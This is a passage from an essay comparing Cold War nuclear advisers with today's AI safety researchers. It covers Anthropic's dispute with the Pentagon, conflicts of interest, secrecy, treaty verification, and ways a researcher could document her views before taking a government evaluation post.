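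Anthropic had argued that Claude was too unreliable to control weapons, and that warning helped the government. At the hearing in May, two of the three judges suggested that the unpredictability of AI was a good reason to treat Claude as a risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But unpredictability is a weak reason to single out Anthropic, since its competitors' models have the same problem and the Pentagon was buying them.

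Safety advocates can also reply that asking for public rules differs from asking for military control. Congress could ban the use of AI for mass surveillance of Americans, and the ban would bind the Pentagon as well as its suppliers. Anthropic tried to impose by contract a limit that the law did not, which left it open to the charge that a private company was overruling an elected government.

### The case for careful suppliers

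Amodei defends military work by arguing first that democracies need advanced AI to protect themselves from autocracies. He says Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue to stop firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party from using Claude. On this view, a company that understands how its models fail is a safer supplier than one that does not, and if it refuses military work, the military will buy from a less careful company. Hegseth made the last point when he told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns.

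Some people with long experience of the military agreed that restrictions could be compatible with national defence. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Emelia Probasco, who studies military AI at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that the dispute had created a false choice between safety and national security.

The Pentagon replaced Anthropic with OpenAI within hours, which showed how little it would lose if one supplier refused. But Anthropic's refusal made domestic surveillance a public issue, and this may have led OpenAI to amend its agreement soon afterwards. If so, Anthropic had more influence after putting its place as a supplier at risk than during months of private negotiation, when it was making concessions.

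Even an accepted limit may not restrain much. Peter Asaro, a co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, pointed to Israeli systems that reportedly use AI to produce long lists of targets for a human to approve. Such a system would fall outside a narrow ban on fully autonomous weapons, because a person makes the final decision. The protection this offers depends on how carefully that person checks each target, which Anthropic would have no way of finding out.

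## How far does the Cold War record apply to AI safety?

Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms because it owned Claude. The Cold War weapons laboratories never had that choice, since the government owned the bombs, the material in them and the designs. Companies build nearly all AI systems. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, count 51 notable machine-learning models built by firms in 2023 and two built by governments.

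### Ownership, pay and dependence

Private ownership of AI laboratories makes it easier for a safety researcher to leave government. A physicist who lost his clearance could not work on warheads anywhere in the country, but an AI evaluator who resigns can join a company or a non-profit and keep studying advanced models. Her advice to government may also matter less than a physicist's did. When the General Advisory Committee opposed the hydrogen bomb, it was advising the only American body that could build one. An evaluator today advises officials who do not build the models and may be unable to stop a release. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) describes AI laboratories as able to alter global security faster than states can design regulations.

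A leading AI company resembles Livermore more closely than a government testing centre does, because people there build the technology full time among others who believe in the work. A company may therefore do more than a government agency to shape what a safety researcher believes. Some people have worked in both settings. Jason Pruet was a guest scientist at Los Alamos when he co-wrote *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), and the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* lists him as a panellist from OpenAI the following July.

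Pay probably makes AI researchers more likely to soften their positions than Cold War advisers were. JASON's members earned $850 a day in 2004 and kept their university salaries, while many AI researchers own shares or options in the companies whose models they would be judging. If a bad test result delayed a release and cut the share price by a tenth, a researcher with $2 million in shares would lose $200,000, or about 235 days of JASON's fee. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) explains that federal conflict-of-interest rules may require recruits to sell such holdings, which deters people from taking short appointments. Selling would remove her financial incentive to soften and leave her with enough money to resign.

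The essay *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* argues that long hours among colleagues on similar pay distort people's judgement about safety. Some employees have spoken out anyway. In September 2026 a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, and Fortune (2026) reported that two serving colleagues, including the company's head of alignment science, Evan Hubinger, had confirmed parts of it. By contrast, when the physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in late 1944, he kept his reasons from his colleagues under pressure from the authorities.

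The American government also depends more on outside experts than it did in the Cold War. The Institute for Law & AI found that most of the people who could handle an AI emergency work outside government. Even the faster hiring routes usually take three to six months, and a top-secret clearance can take more than a year. An experienced evaluator is therefore hard to replace, which should make officials more willing to listen to her. But the government doesn't necessarily depend on any particular expert; the Pentagon, for example, replaced Anthropic within hours.

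Dependence has helped groups more than individuals. Palladium's *When Elite Physicists Advised Washington* (2022) describes JASON as a tight-knit network of peers. JASON could refuse the Pentagon's nominees and survive, but government AI testers cannot choose even their own director. Clearance rules also keep researchers who are not citizens from joining the testers, and may deter people who have used drugs. A difference in views between evaluators and outsiders could therefore start with who is able or willing to join.

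### Secrets, accidents and verification

Congress made nuclear data secret by default, whereas AI researchers publish a great deal. Anyone can also download models somewhat less capable than the best, so outsiders can rerun many tests. When a cleared official says outsiders would agree with him if they knew what he knew, they can often check. This should weaken cleared officials' habit of dismissing outsiders, which Daniel Ellsberg described. For unreleased models and military uses, though, an evaluator may face two sets of secrecy rules. Khlaaf and West point out that corporate secrecy protects the developers, while military classification hides how the armed forces use their models.

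Outsiders can see some of AI's harms, much as parents in St Louis could see fallout in their children's teeth. They can study what chatbots tell people or whether a hiring program is biased, but the most dangerous abilities are harder for them to study. In *Locked Down*, Leicht observes that the worst risks seem to be emerging from the most safety-conscious organisations, because only they have access to sufficiently capable models. He expects this to be temporary. Until it changes, the public has to rely on insiders for the evidence behind the most serious warnings, and insiders have to persuade people who have seen no AI disaster comparable to Hiroshima.

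Limits on AI would also be harder to verify than limits on nuclear tests, because a training run doesn't produce tremors that other countries can detect, as a large explosion does. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* cites Sputnik and the Chinese company DeepSeek's cheap models as cases where governments had badly misjudged a rival's progress. War on the Rocks suggests asking what inspectors would have to observe, who would have to reveal it, what else the inspectors would learn, and whether they would discover a violation in time. It also warns that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint.

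Counting advanced chips may be the most practical way to verify AI agreements. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history. One of them, by Baker, argues that inspecting hardware could make verification about as manageable for AI as it was for nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues, by contrast, that smugglers already get advanced chips into China and that better algorithms can make up for having fewer chips.

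This difficulty makes technical insiders more important and their proposals easier to delay. Albert Latter's big-hole theory gave opponents of the test ban a reason to delay it. Opponents of a limit on chips could get a similar reason if somebody calculated that a company might train a dangerous model on fewer chips than a treaty allowed. They could then demand that negotiators wait for a better detection method.

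### When safety work helps the military

Some nuclear safety devices did little to make the weapons more useful in war. Klyman and Piliero give the example of permissive action links. These coded locks prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon but do not increase its explosive power. They say the United States shared the technology with the Soviet Union because each country was safer if the other's weapons were locked.

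AI safety research is harder to separate from military usefulness. Much of it concerns alignment, or getting AI systems to do what people intend, which armies also want. Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The most important question nobody’s asking about AI* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026) that successful alignment could give a government "extremely obedient employees" who never questioned an order. He would prefer models with a moral sense of their own, but admits that a military might find those even more frightening.

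A safety researcher could keep all her original demands, do the work she joined to do, and still make AI more useful in war. The closest Cold War parallel is missile defence research, which also helped engineers disguise their own side's warheads. Refusing to do alignment research would not clearly be safer, because the military might then use models that nobody could control.

### The case for using nuclear history

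Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because we can learn as much from a failed policy as from a successful one. Her review includes the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. Boudreaux, whose work she covers, concludes that the Soviets rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and that rivals would take the same view of an AI agreement that locked in one country's lead. But most of the works she reviews are about treaties, institutions and regulation, and contain little about what happened to the scientists.

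Matias applies the record to the experts themselves. His strongest argument is that their incentives do not depend on which technology is involved. Experts can gain money and influence by warning about a dangerous technology, especially if they also say that only more research can make it safe. He suspects that insiders can now define "safety" and "alignment" to suit themselves, as Wilson's arms controllers could with "stability". He also distrusts the media's picture of the heroic whistleblower, because it can let people go on profiting from an industry they mildly criticise.

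This is a good reason to ask who pays an expert, but the answer is weak evidence of whether the expert is right. Matias admits that independent scientists like him are also making a financial argument, since they want steady jobs for outside evaluators. Wilson was more cautious about the present. He told the Harvard Gazette that he had a "hunch" that Silicon Valley now supplies some of the most influential experts of this kind, and that it might take a future historian to find out.

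Others draw different lessons from the same history. Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, considers nuclear arms control remarkably successful and partly credits the many strategic analysts behind it. Spicker, who trained as a physicist, once believed it was better to have principled scientists in the room than not, but is now less sure. He wants AI researchers to treat ethics as part of their work from the start, because they understand the technology better than the people who will use it.

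Some of the precedents are weaker than they look. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes a civilian board to oversee a single national project to build very advanced AI. Its precedent is the Interim Committee, which advised President Truman on the atomic bomb in 1945, but that committee is a better example of co-optation than of oversight. According to the paper, the government set it up partly to appease worried scientists, many of whom then disagreed with its advice. Several wrote the Franck Report, which argued against bombing a Japanese city without a demonstration first, and about 70 signed a petition by the physicist Leo Szilard.

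### The case against the comparison

AI Frontiers makes the strongest case against modeling AI policy on nuclear policy. AI has uses throughout the economy and no ingredient as easy to control as plutonium or enriched uranium. Its military value also grows gradually, since a slightly better model usually gives only a slight advantage, whereas even one old-fashioned nuclear bomb transforms a country's position. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) calls it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that inspectors can count and cap.

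These objections weaken the case for an AI treaty more than they weaken the comparison between nuclear and AI advisers. The officials James Thomson described kept quiet about Vietnam to stay effective, a motive that did not depend on nuclear technology. But AI's many uses do make it harder to detect when an adviser has softened her position. A nuclear adviser's demands usually concerned a few things, such as tests, warheads and interceptors. An AI researcher who shifts her focus from loss of control to cyberattacks may have narrowed her demands, or may simply have a new assignment.

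The two sides disagree most sharply over whether private ownership can last. In Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, Noah Smith endorses the technology analyst Ben Thompson's argument that if a private company had developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the military, the government would have had every incentive to destroy it. Smith adds that a state has to keep its monopoly on force. Patel replies that AI is more like industrialisation than a bomb, that governments restricted particular weapons without taking over every factory, and that the Pentagon could buy AI from several other companies. Either side can quote Amodei, who has compared AI with both nuclear weapons and the industrial revolution.

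If Thompson and Smith are right, the Cold War record will become more relevant, because researchers could end up working in secret by default for one powerful employer, much like the physicists at Livermore. If Patel is right, researchers will keep more chances to leave and speak, but a government will also find it easier to replace a supplier it loses.

### What might keep an insider independent?

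Having a job to return to makes it easier to resign, but the Vietnam barrier project suggests that it does little to make people resign. George Kistiakowsky had a professorship at Harvard when he left the project. Many of his colleagues on the project also had university posts, and most of them stayed. They all faced the same war at the same time, so this is a fairly good comparison.

When advocates write down their positions before joining, the record mostly helps other people judge what happened later. Kistiakowsky's letters to President Johnson about ending the war show that he opposed it before he took the barrier job. The evidence that such records help historians is strong, but there is almost none that they keep the writer independent. Arthur Compton wrote down his opposition to the hydrogen bomb in 1945 and changed his position within a few years.

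If Hans Bethe had published a list of his consulting clients in 1968, readers could have taken it into account when judging his article on missile defence, and there would be less argument about him now. But Matias reports Wilson's finding that Cold War experts used conflict-of-interest policies to protect themselves from accountability. Nobody seems to have compared advisers who disclosed their income with similar advisers who did not, so the evidence on whether disclosure helps is weak.

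Kistiakowsky is again the best example in favor of agreeing in advance on limits that would trigger resignation. He took the barrier job on the understanding that the barrier might replace the bombing of North Vietnam, and he resigned when it did not. The Manhattan Project counts against the idea. Many scientists joined it because they feared a German bomb. When that fear proved unfounded, Rotblat left, but nearly everyone else stayed, even after Germany surrendered. They had never formally agreed to leave, so a written limit with a review date might work better, but two cases are too few to tell.

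The public could not use JASON's findings on the bombing of North Vietnam until they leaked, which supports a right to publish. Richard Garwin's public testimony against the supersonic airliner is mixed evidence, since it helped to stop the project but also helped to reduce Nixon's trust in his science advisers. There is fairly good evidence that publishing increases influence, but officials may not tolerate publication for long, as the halt to CAISI's reports showed.

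Allies who stay outside can act on what insiders know. Residents near the planned sites of the Sentinel missile defence system did this when they fought it, and they clearly helped to change policy. The evidence that outside allies keep an insider from softening or going quiet is much weaker. Kistiakowsky turned down an invitation to join an antiwar effort because he wanted to protect his secret project.

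### A researcher with an offer

Suppose a researcher at a non-profit has called for strict limits on AI companies, and the American government offers her a cleared post evaluating unreleased models. She wants other people to be able to tell in three years whether her views have changed. Before she accepts, she could record:

- her position on ten specific restrictions, such as giving a public body the power to block a release;
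- her estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by a stated year, and what she would demand if models improved faster than she expects;
- the evidence that would make her drop or add each demand;
- how often she spoke publicly in the past year, and whom she criticised;
- the new employer's rules on speaking and publishing, as far as she may disclose them;
- her salary, shares and any promise of a job afterwards;
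- the events that would make her resign, and the dates on which she will check for them;
- the names of five outside colleagues with similar views who agree to answer the same questions every year.

An advocate who joins a national security institution should include statements from before the job offer in the record of her views, because she may already have toned them down to get the job. An archive or a lawyer could keep a dated copy. Each year she would answer the same questions without using secret information, and her answers would be sealed after any review her employer requires.

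Say that she and her colleagues all begin by supporting eight of the ten restrictions, and that she makes 12 public statements a year. Some possible results after three years are:

| Restrictions she supports | Colleagues' average | Her public statements a year | Likeliest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 0 | Went silent without changing her view |
| 5 | 8 | 12 | Softened, possibly because of the post |
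| 5 | 5 | 12 | Softened, probably because of events that affected everyone |
| 10 | 8 | 0 | Hardened in private and went silent |

If an advocate goes silent after joining a national security institution, her employer's rules would help to show whether she had to. If she softened while her colleagues did not, secret evidence might have persuaded her. Once the government released that evidence, judges could compare it with her earlier list of what would change her mind. They should also read her individual answers, because the number of restrictions she supports could stay at eight even if she softened, for example by dropping the power to block a release and adding a requirement to file reports.

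She might also give consistent answers just because she knows people will compare them. Interviews with colleagues and private letters could help test for this. She should assume that someone hostile may read the file, as happened with Oppenheimer's advice on the hydrogen bomb. If the file contains a frank list of reasons to resign, she could lose her clearance before she starts.
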